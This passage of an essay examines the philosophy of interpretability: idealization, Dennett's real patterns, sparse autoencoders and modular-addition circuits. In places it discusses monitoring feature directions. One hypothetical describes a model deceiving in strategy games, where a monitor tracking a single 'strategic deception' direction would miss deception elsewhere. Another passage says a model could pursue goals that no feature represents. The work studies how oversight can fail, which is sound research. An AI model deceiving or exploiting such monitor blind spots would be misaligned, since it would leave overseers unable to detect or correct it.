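A different SAE might give a different account of the same refusal. With a larger dictionary, for instance, "toxic gas" may split into directions for particular gases, an effect called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues say that people often see this as a problem because they assume there is one true way to divide up a network. They would rather judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. Sullivan similarly suggests that when a method fails as a minimalist idealization, researchers can use several models together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds that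 each capture something the other misses. But she adds that this requires a rule for weighing the models when they conflict, and that several explanations at once can confuse people.

### Is "idealization" just an excuse?

A critic may suspect that researchers call an error an idealization when they can't get rid of it. Sullivan shares this worry and warns against declaring an idealization successful by fiat. Her treatment of the ideal gas law suggests that an idealization needs an independent explanation of why the omitted part does not matter.

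For gases, physicists can derive such an account from statistical mechanics, the theory that explains the behaviour of a gas by its molecules:

pressure × volume ÷ (amount × constant × temperature) = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

Here *v* is the volume per mole, and B and C depend on the temperature and the kind of gas. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. The later terms come from molecules interacting in pairs, in threes and so on, and they shrink as the gas gets thinner. We can also use the formula to predict when the idealization will fail. With the van der Waals figures for carbon dioxide, B/v is about −0.4 percent in the 25-litre container and about −21 percent in half a litre. RIVM had no comparable reason to think that nitrogen from roads stops mattering after 5 kilometres.

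We have an account of this kind for interference between features. If directions in a space of *n* dimensions are random, the dot product of any two is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 1/64 when *n* is 4,096. Suppose 50 features are active with strength 1. Their effects on the readout of an absent feature are as often negative as positive, so they largely cancel, and the total is typically about √50/64, or 0.11. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would hardly ever give a false alarm. This follows from geometry and doesn't rely on the monitor's past success. The account also shows that false alarms are more likely when related features are active, because their directions are not random. If ten of the active features each have a dot product of 0.1 with the absent one, they alone raise its readout by 1, twice the threshold.

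Reconstruction error is harder to justify, because we cannot learn from the dictionary's geometry what the dictionary left out. The Google DeepMind team had this problem when it could not say how low the error had to be for a given purpose. A researcher who believes the error is noise that later layers ignore can test this by replacing it with random noise of the same size. If the real error affects the output more than the random noise does, later layers are probably using something in it.

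Demanding an independent account in every case is less strict than it may seem, because measurements can provide one. The ideal gas law dates from 1834, and scientists used it successfully long before they could derive the corrections. But they didn't have to rely on its success alone, because in the 1840s the French chemist Henri Victor Regnault measured how far real gases depart from it. Such measurements are enough if they cover the conditions in which people use the law, just as Friedman's comparison is enough to show that eye colour doesn't matter.

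Fleisher points out that scientists often can understand a complex system only through their models, and have to judge those models by their predictions and other virtues. This is a fair defense of evolutionary biologists, who can't rerun the history of vampire bats without sexual reproduction. Interpretability researchers can remove part of an activation and run the network again, so we can reasonably expect more evidence from them.

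Potochnik's idealizations need a different kind of account, since the omitted factors do matter. The biologist has to show that helping is still advantageous when the population is finite and the bats reproduce sexually. Philosophers call this robustness analysis: varying the unrealistic assumptions to see whether the result still holds. Fuller (2025) reports that many philosophers consider it a plausible solution to the problem of such assumptions. It can only test assumptions that someone varies. If ten SAEs of different sizes all find the same "danger" direction, the result does not depend on the size of the dictionary. But all ten rebuild activations as weighted sums of straight directions, so their agreement is no evidence that leaving out curves is harmless. To find that out, someone has to fit a description that allows curves and compare the results.

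## The real-patterns case: a description can be true at one level of detail

Defenders of idealization call simplified descriptions false but explain why they are worth keeping. Daniel Dennett thought that many such descriptions are true, as long as one also says how often they fail. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a position between that of some philosophers who took beliefs to be as real as viruses and that of others who wanted to drop beliefs from science altogether.

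### Bars and noise

Dennett printed six frames, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In every row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so a clean frame shows five black bars, a pattern he called "bar code". The program that made the frames also changed some dots at random, only a few in one frame but so many in another that nobody could see the bars.

We can send a frame by reporting its 900 dots one by one, which Dennett calls the bit map. This takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Sending the rule for the bars and then the exceptions often takes fewer bits. It takes 10 bits to pick out one dot among 900, so if nine dots are wrong, the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule adds little. If 225 dots are wrong, listing them one at a time would take 2,250 bits, more than the bit map, but the most efficient code needs only about 730. If half the dots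 are wrong, sending the rule saves nothing.

On Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Naming the frames "A", "B" and so on doesn't provide a shorter description, because the names have to belong to a system that could name any possible frame, and such a system needs names 900 bits long.

More than one description of a frame can be true. When 225 dots are wrong, "bar code" is false if it means that every dot fits. But "bar code with 25 percent noise" is true, and so is the bar code rule with a full list of exceptions. A person who doesn't care where the noise falls loses nothing by leaving out the list.

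Several patterns can also be real in the same data. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) gives an example from oceanography. The sea is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. Apart from this, it is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because the Earth's mass is unevenly distributed, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. The description "a slightly flattened sphere" is very short but leaves errors of tens of metres. Adding the other patterns makes the description longer and more accurate.

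### Between instrumentalism and strict realism

Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts its errors as noise. Brown has found some order in that noise, and his more complicated pattern is wrong only 5 percent of the time. Suppose that Jones is wrong 30 percent of the time and that both bet a dollar at even odds. Jones gains 40 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones earns $1.20 while Brown earns 90 cents. Brown may claim that his pattern is the real one, and Jones can answer that if his own were an illusion, he would be broke. Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Which one to use depends on how much is lost through errors and how much calculation is practical.

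The gambler's interests affect his choice, but not whether he wins. This separates Dennett from the instrumentalist, who can leave open whether a useful concept describes anything. For Dennett, a pattern is there even if everyone misses it. If we encoded the dots of a frame as letters and digits, most readers would think the string was random, but the short description would still exist. People can also believe in patterns that aren't there. Astrologers have an elaborate system, but Dennett remarks that people have got rich only by selling it to others, never by betting on it. For neural networks, his view is close to a constructive empiricism that counts activations as observable.

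The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a strict realist, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see dimly in people's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as structures in the brain. Some of Dennett's frames were made in a similar way: a program drew perfect bars and then spoiled them. For others, he scattered black dots densely around certain columns and thinly elsewhere, then repeatedly picked small vertical strips of three dots and gave each strip its majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although no step had drawn a bar. A close look at the edges can reveal which process made a frame, but Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both kinds as bar code.

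He also denies that there must be one correct list of a person's beliefs. Two accounts of a person could both predict her well for years and still disagree about particular decisions, with neither more accurate overall. In that case, he says, no deeper fact settles which beliefs she really has.

### Gliders

Dennett's best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. The cells don't move, but a shape of five cells, called a glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps.

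Suppose we want to know where a glider in Conway's Game of Life will be after 400 steps. We can apply the rule to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid, which takes 16 million updates, or we can divide 400 by 4 and move the glider 100 cells diagonally. The shortcut gives the exact answer unless the glider runs into other live cells. "A glider is moving southeast" is therefore true as a description of shapes, even though the cells themselves don't move.

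Activations are like the cells, since researchers can list them all, and feature directions would be like the gliders. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, warns against taking the comparison too far. A glider shows up only in data about the cells, whereas scientists usually accept an object as real after finding it in several independent ways. Physicists accepted that atoms exist when very different methods gave the same number of atoms for a given amount of matter. By this standard, the case that a feature direction is real is stronger if a probe, a steering experiment and an SAE all lead to it.

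### Cubes and eggs

Interpretability researchers have discussed a toy network trained on twenty pictures to name four types of object: red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One layer has a direction for colour and another for shape, and the next layer uses both to choose a name. We can write the two readouts as a pair, with 1 for red and −1 for blue, then 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube is (1, 1) and a blue egg is (−1, −1). The earlier layer also has weaker directions for properties that carry a little extra information, such as a furry surface, which makes a blue egg more likely.

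We can describe this layer by its two main properties, by four object types with a direction each, or by a list of the twenty pictures and the network's response to each. All of these descriptions give the right names for the twenty pictures, but they differ on new ones:

| Description | What it predicts | Where it goes wrong | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two properties | The response to any mix of colour and shape, and the effect of changing either | Objects for which fur or another omitted property tips the decision | Predicting responses to new combinations and changing the network's behaviour |
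| Four object types | Similar behaviour for all objects of one type | Purple cubes, and unusual objects within a type | Testing the network one type at a time |
| Twenty memorized cases | The exact response to each of the twenty pictures | No prediction for a twenty-first picture | Checking a network that will only ever receive these pictures |

The two-property description has the clearest advantage when training leaves out a combination. Suppose the network has never seen a red cube. The two-property description still predicts that its first red cube will produce (1, 1), because the network has learned "red" from red eggs and "cube" from blue cubes. The four-type description has no direction for red cubes, so it can't predict what one will produce.

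The two descriptions also differ on interventions. According to the two-property description, lowering the colour readout by 2 turns a red cube into a blue cube and a red egg into a blue egg. The four-type description can record both changes, but it gives no reason to expect them to be the same.

Four types can describe a larger network better than two properties. If red cubes have effects there that neither red eggs nor blue cubes share, the four activations may no longer lie in one plane, and a description using only colour and shape will leave out what is special about each type. But an SAE might also learn four types for a reason unrelated to how the network computes. SAEs are trained to use few active directions, and each picture needs two in the two-property description, one for colour and one for shape, but only one in the four-type description. With an even larger dictionary, an SAE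 might give each picture its own direction and reconstruct all twenty activations perfectly.

By Dennett's standard, the list of memorized cases is the bit map. With four possible names, each answer takes 2 bits, so the list takes 40 bits for 20 pictures and 40,000 bits for 20,000. The rule that turns colour and shape into a name stays the same length. But some facts, such as celebrities' birth dates, follow no rule, so a network that reproduces them has presumably memorized them, and a list is the right way to describe what it has learned.

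Dividing inputs into types is useful for testing even if the network does not compute with those types. If it treats all red cubes nearly alike, a tester can examine four types instead of every possible picture. The tester still has to check this, because a furry red cube may be an exception.

Researchers have moved between such descriptions while studying a small network that adds numbers as on a clock face. They first ran one layer on every possible input and concluded that it multiplies certain quantities, but they didn't know how. Later work found that the layer approximates an integral. The earlier check remained valid because it covered only the layer's inputs and outputs.

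### Smith's argument against a single list of features

We know the network in the toy example has directions for colour and shape because we stipulated them. In a 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis, Smith questions whether a trained language model has any comparable set of directions, one for each simple concept.

It is unclear what counts as one simple concept. "Dog" might be simple, or it might be a compound of "greyhound", "poodle" and the other breeds. Smith imagines a network that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. A large enough SAE could learn nine directions, one for each coloured shape. With enough directions, it could learn one for every input, which would explain nothing. Smith compares this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about Funes, a man who remembers everything and invents a separate name for every number. Dennett makes the same point in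 his remark about naming frames, which is that a list of names for individual cases isn't a shorter description of them.

Smith also argues that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a direction in a language model played a similar role, someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to interpret it. In small language models, Smith found directions that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but the texts that produced the strongest activations across the whole data set suggested narrower roles. Even a correct label can leave most of a direction's role unexplained. A direction labeled "Arabic" might respond only to the letters or also to the grammar.

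His third argument, taken from an earlier essay by Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge without storing it anywhere. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. Its knowledge is tacit if it behaves as the knowledge requires but no part of it represents that knowledge. For example, a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though nothing in the bird represents them.

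Some tacit knowledge is unavoidable. A chess player may picture the board in her mind, but she still has to choose a move on the pictured board, which is the same problem again. If choosing a move always required consulting another representation, she would never finish choosing, so she must have some abilities she can use without consulting one.

Smith's example from AI is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's estimate of a position may be readable from its activations. But if the program chooses a move because of positions the search reaches many moves ahead, some variable will record the choice, while the reason for it is spread across the whole search. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind in the weights of a language model, so the example shows that tacit knowledge is possible in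 AI systems but doesn't show that it is common in language models.

The same may be true of goals. A bacterium behaves in ways that tend to help it reproduce, although it does not represent reproduction as a goal. In Dennett's terms, its pursuit of reproduction is a real pattern in its behaviour. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, even a complete list of its feature directions might not include the goal.

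In his later review, Smith wished his title had called the strong hypothesis wrong. He wrote that the regress was probably always fatal to the idea that each direction carries a single meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to know how the feature understands the concept. A defender can answer that a direction doesn't have to understand anything if later layers respond to it appropriately. But then, as Smith had argued, its meaning lies in those responses, and we can't determine it from the direction alone. Smith found it more defensible to say that networks compute mainly with directions, whether or not people can interpret them, though he remained sceptical of this too.

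In the review, Smith noted that people still find SAEs valuable for exploring and debugging models, but he left open whether they are worth developing. He thought they were useful as approximations rather than as a way to find a model's true variables. On Dennett's account, such an approximation can describe something real if it captures a pattern and its error rate is reported honestly.

### Does every useful description then count as true?

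A critic may object that "real relative to a purpose" lets in too much, since almost any description is useful for something. McAllister makes a more sweeping objection, that if any pattern in data is real, then all of them are. For any data and any pattern of the same length, we can write:

data = pattern + remainder

So every pattern is in the data at some level of noise. The equation for SAEs has the same weakness.

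McAllister wants a test that separates real patterns from bogus ones without relying on our preferences, and he thinks neither prediction nor compression provides one. If a pattern fits new data worse than old data, we learn only that it comes with more noise in the new data. Any limit on acceptable noise, such as 10 percent, is a convention. How well a pattern compresses the data depends on what else affects them. A pattern with a genuine cause may shorten the description of the data in one experiment but not in another, where other causes have much larger effects. He concludes that every pattern, however arbitrary, is the trace of some combination of causes.

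The equation holds for every pattern, but most patterns save no bits. Suppose someone describes one of Dennett's clean frames as having bars nine dots wide, when they are ten. The description gets 45 of the 90 dots in each row wrong. Correcting the errors dot by dot takes as many bits as sending the bit map, and a person who used this pattern to bet on the colours would break even. Both results hold whatever the pattern is used for.

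We can do the same accounting for an SAE. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries of 8 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total. The SAE describes the activation with 50 of its 65,536 directions. Naming a direction takes 16 bits and giving its strength takes, say, 8 more, so the description takes 1,200 bits. If we can ignore the reconstruction error for our purpose, we save over 31,000 bits per activation.

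If we have to keep the error, the saving is much smaller. Suppose the error makes up 20 percent of the variance and behaves like random noise. Writing it down to the original precision takes about 1.16 fewer bits per entry than writing the activation itself. Subtracting the 1,200 bits for the directions leaves a saving of about 3,550 bits per activation. The dictionary takes about 2.1 billion bits, so it shortens the total description only after about 600,000 activations. If the activations had no pattern, no dictionary could shorten the description on average, because naming the directions would take at least as many bits as the smaller errors saved.

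Our purpose determines which data to describe, how precisely, and how much error to tolerate. Once we have settled these, we can calculate whether a dictionary saves anything and observe whether it predicts new activations. Ladyman makes this reply for science in general. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell counted any body as a particle if its size made no difference to the investigation, so even a planet can be a particle when we calculate its orbit. But Ladyman adds that "the constraint on what is effective in what context comes from the world", so classical mechanics won't work for electrons, whatever our purpose.

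Other philosophers have tried to make Dennett's test stricter. Ladyman and Don Ross, whose definition McAllister quotes, count a pattern as real only if no simpler real pattern predicts the same things. In the cubes-and-eggs network, the four object types would fail this test if colour and shape predicted everything about them. McAllister objects that the rule allows at most one real pattern in any set of data, and that nobody has given a reason to expect only one. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) instead considers how hard it is to interpret a system as having the pattern, and argues that a short program is enough to do so when the pattern is really there. A linear probe does well by this measure because it is only a weighted sum. A large non-linear probe does worse because it may itself perform much of the computation that its user attributes to the network.

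McAllister's objection still applies to a realist who infers from a successful description that the network contains a separate part for each direction. Compression is measured over the data as a whole, and it can be greatest for a description that teaches us little. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, describing only the direction that accounts for most of the variance would compress the activations extremely well but leave out most of the content. A direction that matters for one rare but dangerous request might save almost no bits. To find it, a researcher has to choose data in which such requests are common, or measure errors in the model's answers instead of its activations.

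## Does predictive success single out one description?

Dennett accepted that two accounts of a person could predict her equally well for years, with no deeper fact to settle which is right. Realists about feature directions can't accept this so easily. If two incompatible descriptions of a network make the same predictions, the no-miracles argument supports both equally, so it gives no reason to believe one rather than the other. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

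Some ties in predictive success are permanent. Van Fraassen's example is Newton's belief that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. Newton's laws predict the same observable motions if the whole solar system drifts through space at a constant speed, so no observation could show that he was right. Other ties last only until someone finds a test for which the descriptions predict different results. Interpretability researchers face both kinds.

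### A change of coordinates

A layer typically begins by multiplying the incoming activation by a table of weights. Let A be any reversible change of coordinates, and A⁻¹ the change that reverses it. Then:

weights × activation = (weights × A⁻¹) × (A × activation)

On the right, the activation has new coordinates and the weights have changed to compensate, so the result is the same for every input.

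Suppose we replace the colour and shape readouts of the cubes-and-eggs network with half their sum and half their difference:

| Object | Colour, shape | Half-sum, half-difference |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Red egg | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Blue cube | −1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Blue egg | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

We can recover colour by adding the new numbers and shape by subtracting the second from the first. If the next layer scores "red cube" by adding colour and shape, it can get the same score by doubling the first new number, which is their half-sum. Interventions don't single out one description either. To turn a red cube into a blue one, we can lower colour by 2 in the old coordinates or lower both numbers by 1 in the new ones.

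If this is only a change of units, it is as harmless as giving a temperature in Fahrenheit. The conflict starts when one researcher claims that the network itself works with colour and shape, and another claims that it works with "red cube versus blue egg" and "red egg versus blue cube". To choose between these claims, they need an assumption beyond the predictions. Usually they prefer the description with fewer active features, an assumption called sparsity. Here sparsity favours the new coordinates, where each object has only one nonzero number, even though we stipulated that the network works with colour and shape.

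The freedom to change coordinates is limited where a network applies a ReLU, which sets each negative entry to 0, because its effect depends on the coordinates. In the old coordinates, a red egg is (1, −1), and a ReLU changes this to (1, 0). In the new coordinates, the same egg is (0, 1), which a ReLU leaves unchanged, so the colour is still 1 and the shape is still −1. Where a network applies a ReLU, there is therefore more reason to treat its individual neurons as the units than to treat other axes that way. But researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output, and the network's design doesn't single out any axes there.

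### Adding on a clock face

We can examine whether these ties disappear when a network is small enough to check on every possible input. The best-studied case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 makes 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add on a clock with 113 hours. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so they could run the network on all of them.

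They found that the network turns each number into an angle. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network uses five such clocks with different speeds. On one, each step of 1 goes 14/113 of the way round, and on another, 35/113. Each clock scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, and only the right answer gets the top score on all five.

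The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, so it needs products to add two angles:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The evidence for this account was strong. Ten directions in the middle layer carried the predicted cosines and sines of the sum, and the formulas explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in each readout. When Nanda and colleagues removed these directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing. When they replaced 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with fitted formulas, the network's error measure rose by only 3 percent and its accuracy stayed the same. They wrote that they had "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm.

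But a neuron of this kind can't multiply. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a ReLU. By running every input, the researchers had established what the middle layer produces, but not how. One of them later guessed that it uses differences of squares:

x × y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) ÷ 4

For 3 and 5, this gives (64 − 4) ÷ 4 = 15. A neuron can add x and y, and several ReLUs together can approximate the squaring function with straight line segments. A layer that worked this way could therefore have produced the observed outputs.

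### Rectangles under a curve

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined the weights of individual neurons and found a different mechanism. Their network was also slightly different, with a 59-hour clock and a step before the middle layer that averaged the positions of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 9 o'clock and 5 o'clock lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, so the middle layer has to double this angle to reach the sum, 14, which is 2 o'clock.

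Each neuron has its own angle, φ. The neuron's output is roughly the ReLU of a cosine shifted by φ, and its weight for each possible answer is a cosine shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The angles of the different neurons lie roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. Calculus gives the exact area:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(2s − t)

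Here *s* is half the angle of the sum, *t* is the angle of a possible answer, and φ runs once around the circle. The result is greatest when *t* equals 2*s*, the angle of the right answer. No neuron has to multiply the two inputs or square anything.

For the four clocks in their main network, the rectangles missed the exact area by 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron used the same clock for its input and its output, as the account requires. In those 100, the errors were below 10 percent for 82 percent of the clocks. The account fits most of these networks but not all. It also doesn't strictly refute the guess about squares, which concerned the network from 2023. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work reporting that different training settings can lead to different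 circuits for the same task.

Zhong and colleagues had already distinguished two algorithms in 2023. A "clock" network finds the angle of the sum by multiplying, and a "pizza" network averages the two positions and then doubles the angle. The midpoint between 12 and 6 o'clock and the midpoint between 3 and 9 are both the centre of the clock face. A network that averages therefore can't tell these pairs apart on that clock, although the first pair adds up to 6 and the second to 12.

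Because of this weakness, the two algorithms predict different scores for the possible answers. Yip and colleagues compared both predictions with their network's actual scores. The clock formula explained 98 percent of the variance and the pizza formula 86 percent, even though the network averages by design. The discrepancy came from smaller components in the neurons, which run at twice the main frequency and compensate where averaging fails. Someone choosing between the two algorithms by how well they predicted the outputs would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

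In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) doubt that clock networks exist in practice. They downloaded a network that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock and plotted the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. If the network had already found the angle of the sum by that point, the plot should be a circle. Instead it was a filled disc, as one would expect from averaging, and nearly identical to the plot for a pizza network. If they are right, "multiplication" may describe the middle layer's output but not how the layer computes it.

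*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of majority vote, in which each neuron gives a noisy signal and the noise cancels across many neurons. This account relies on the same two facts as the integral, the doubled angles and their even spread around the circle. The two descriptions emphasise different things but can both be true.

### Dictionaries with the same score

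Researchers can test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the same problem by constructing activations whose true features they know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and, as with features in real text, some were far more common than others. The researchers gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active directions.

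All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK found 43 percent of the true directions and the other three types found only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the directions those three found were among the most common. Explained variance therefore could not be used to tell which SAEs had found more of the true directions.

In a simpler test, every feature was equally common. TopK found 99.9 percent of the 3,200 true directions, while a similar method called BatchTopK found 3. Both limit how many directions can be active, but TopK applies the limit to each input and BatchTopK applies it to a batch as a whole. This small change in the sparsity assumption determined whether the SAE found the true directions.

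For real language models, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, mainly on Google's Gemma-2-2B model. In one version, the directions kept their random starting values while the rest of the SAE learned to use them. In another, the directions could move, but only up to about 37 degrees from where they started. The main comparisons were close:

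| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability: how often a language model can tell from a short description whether a direction is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: accuracy in detecting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing: success in changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

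The size of the dictionaries may partly explain this. Among 73,728 directions, some will track a given concept by chance, even if training contributed little.

These results are less damaging to SAEs than they first appear. Training can account for 36 percent of the squared length of a direction that ends up 37 degrees from its random start, so such a direction is far from purely random. SAEs with completely fixed directions did clearly worse on two of the tests, explaining only 58 percent of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on causal editing, though they could match the trained SAEs on probing. The tests can therefore often distinguish learned directions from random ones, but they are poor at distinguishing directions 37 degrees apart. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

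### Different seeds, sizes and circuits

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting values. SAEs with about 131,000 directions each, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of those directions across seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model really uses.

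The low overlap could mean that the SAEs divide up the same activations in incompatible ways. But each SAE could also have learned only part of a larger set of features. If the layer had about 437,000 features and each SAE learned 131,000 of them at random, any two SAEs would share about 30 percent of their features, and every direction could still be real. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because SAEs don't learn features at random. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs learned the most common features first, so two SAEs should share many of those.

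Higher agreement across seeds would not show that the features are correct either, since a bias in the training method could produce the same mistake every time. Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less consistent across seeds than an older type, although TopK did best on the artificial data.

Leask and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a complete list of features that don't break down further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they moved directions from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace existing directions, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been incomplete. They then trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE and found that many of these could be broken down. For example, a direction for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger SAE is therefore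 more complete, but its directions aren't necessarily more basic.

The same problem affects explanations in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that together produce a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed the causal tests that researchers use to match an algorithm to a network. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters, since someone who only wants to predict and control a network may not need a unique explanation.

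The choice between rival descriptions would matter if their predictions later differed. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, a post on an online forum, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose researchers train an SAE on activations from a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and find a direction that they label "strategic deception". The model's deceptions actually come from a more general feature for power dynamics, not a strategic deception feature, and the ones in these games happen to cluster along one direction. Both descriptions fit the games, but a monitor that watches only the "strategic deception" direction will miss deceptions in other settings.

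### What an unrestricted mapping can do

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers first choose a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then use the mapping to change a variable's value in the network and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, some mapping will match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Passing the test is then uninformative, because every network would pass for every algorithm.

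The reason is that a complicated mapping can do the computing itself. Suppose a network with random weights produces a different activation for each pair of numbers. A mapping can work like a huge table that identifies the pair from the activation and lists what the algorithm would have computed at that stage, whether a product or a difference of squares. A second table handles interventions by listing activations that lead the network to produce the required answers. The match is perfect, but we learn nothing about how the network adds. Putnam argued in 1988 that any ordinary physical object carries out any finite computation if we can map its states however we like.

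Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible mapping they matched an algorithm for it in 100 percent of interventions.

### How to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping, usually to weighted sums, which have too little capacity to store a table of answers. Linear probes, for example, did far worse on the Othello network with random weights than on the trained one. But if a network stores a variable along a curve, we may wrongly conclude from a linear mapping that the variable is missing. Sutter and colleagues point out that once we allow some curvature, we have no principled way to decide how much. Success with a linear mapping is still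 evidence for a linear description, because the mapping could have failed, but it isn't evidence against curved alternatives that nobody tried.

Researchers can also train a mapping on some inputs and test it on others. This detects many tables in practice, because a table learned from one set of inputs usually fails on new ones. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of test, since it proves only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited set of examples. But if the table already covers all possible inputs, as it could for modular addition, there are no new inputs to test.

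We could also require independent methods to agree, the standard that Ladyman draws from the history of atoms. This helps only if the methods could have disagreed. For the 59-hour clock, the network's scores suggested one algorithm and its structure suggested another, and Yip and colleagues discovered the smaller components while explaining the conflict. For SAEs, the forum post proposes mixing five real SAE directions with five invented ones and checking whether anyone can tell them apart without the data used to train the SAE. If the real directions reflect how the model computes, researchers should be able to identify them from the model's weights or from how it responds when they push activations along each direction. Directions that merely summarise the data might fail this test.

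Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match a model's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This doesn't rule out descriptions that use other coordinates, because a reversible change of coordinates preserves all the information in the activations. They also see good explanations as a form of compression, but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original data and doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

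The 2025 companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* proposes choosing between explanations by their explanatory virtues, which it draws from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. The physicist David Deutsch values explanations that are hard to vary, so that changing their details would spoil them.

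They think compact proofs are a promising way to put several of these virtues into practice. In a compact proof, a researcher uses an explanation to guarantee something about a network with less work than running every input. Yip and colleagues did this with the integral. Using only the neurons' angles and weights, they proved that the rectangles miss the exact area by at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the clock. The guarantee is weak, since the true errors were 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel out. Even so, someone who has only a list of inputs and outputs can't guarantee anything without going through the whole list. The bound also depends on the details of the explanation, and would be much worse if the neurons' angles were bunched together.

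### Is simplicity evidence of truth?

People often choose between descriptions that predict equally well by picking the simplest. Van Fraassen thinks simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. A simple theory is easier to work with, but nothing guarantees that the world is simple.

Simplicity also depends on how we describe things, as in Miller's weather example. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies networks that multiply numbers on a clock face. Earlier researchers had broken down these networks' weights into the same kinds of waves used for addition and found nearly every frequency, which suggested that the algorithm was messy. The paper instead orders the numbers as successive powers of one number, which turns multiplication into addition. On a 7-hour clock, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we add their positions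 in this list, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which is also 5 on this clock. With the numbers in this order, the networks use only a few frequencies.

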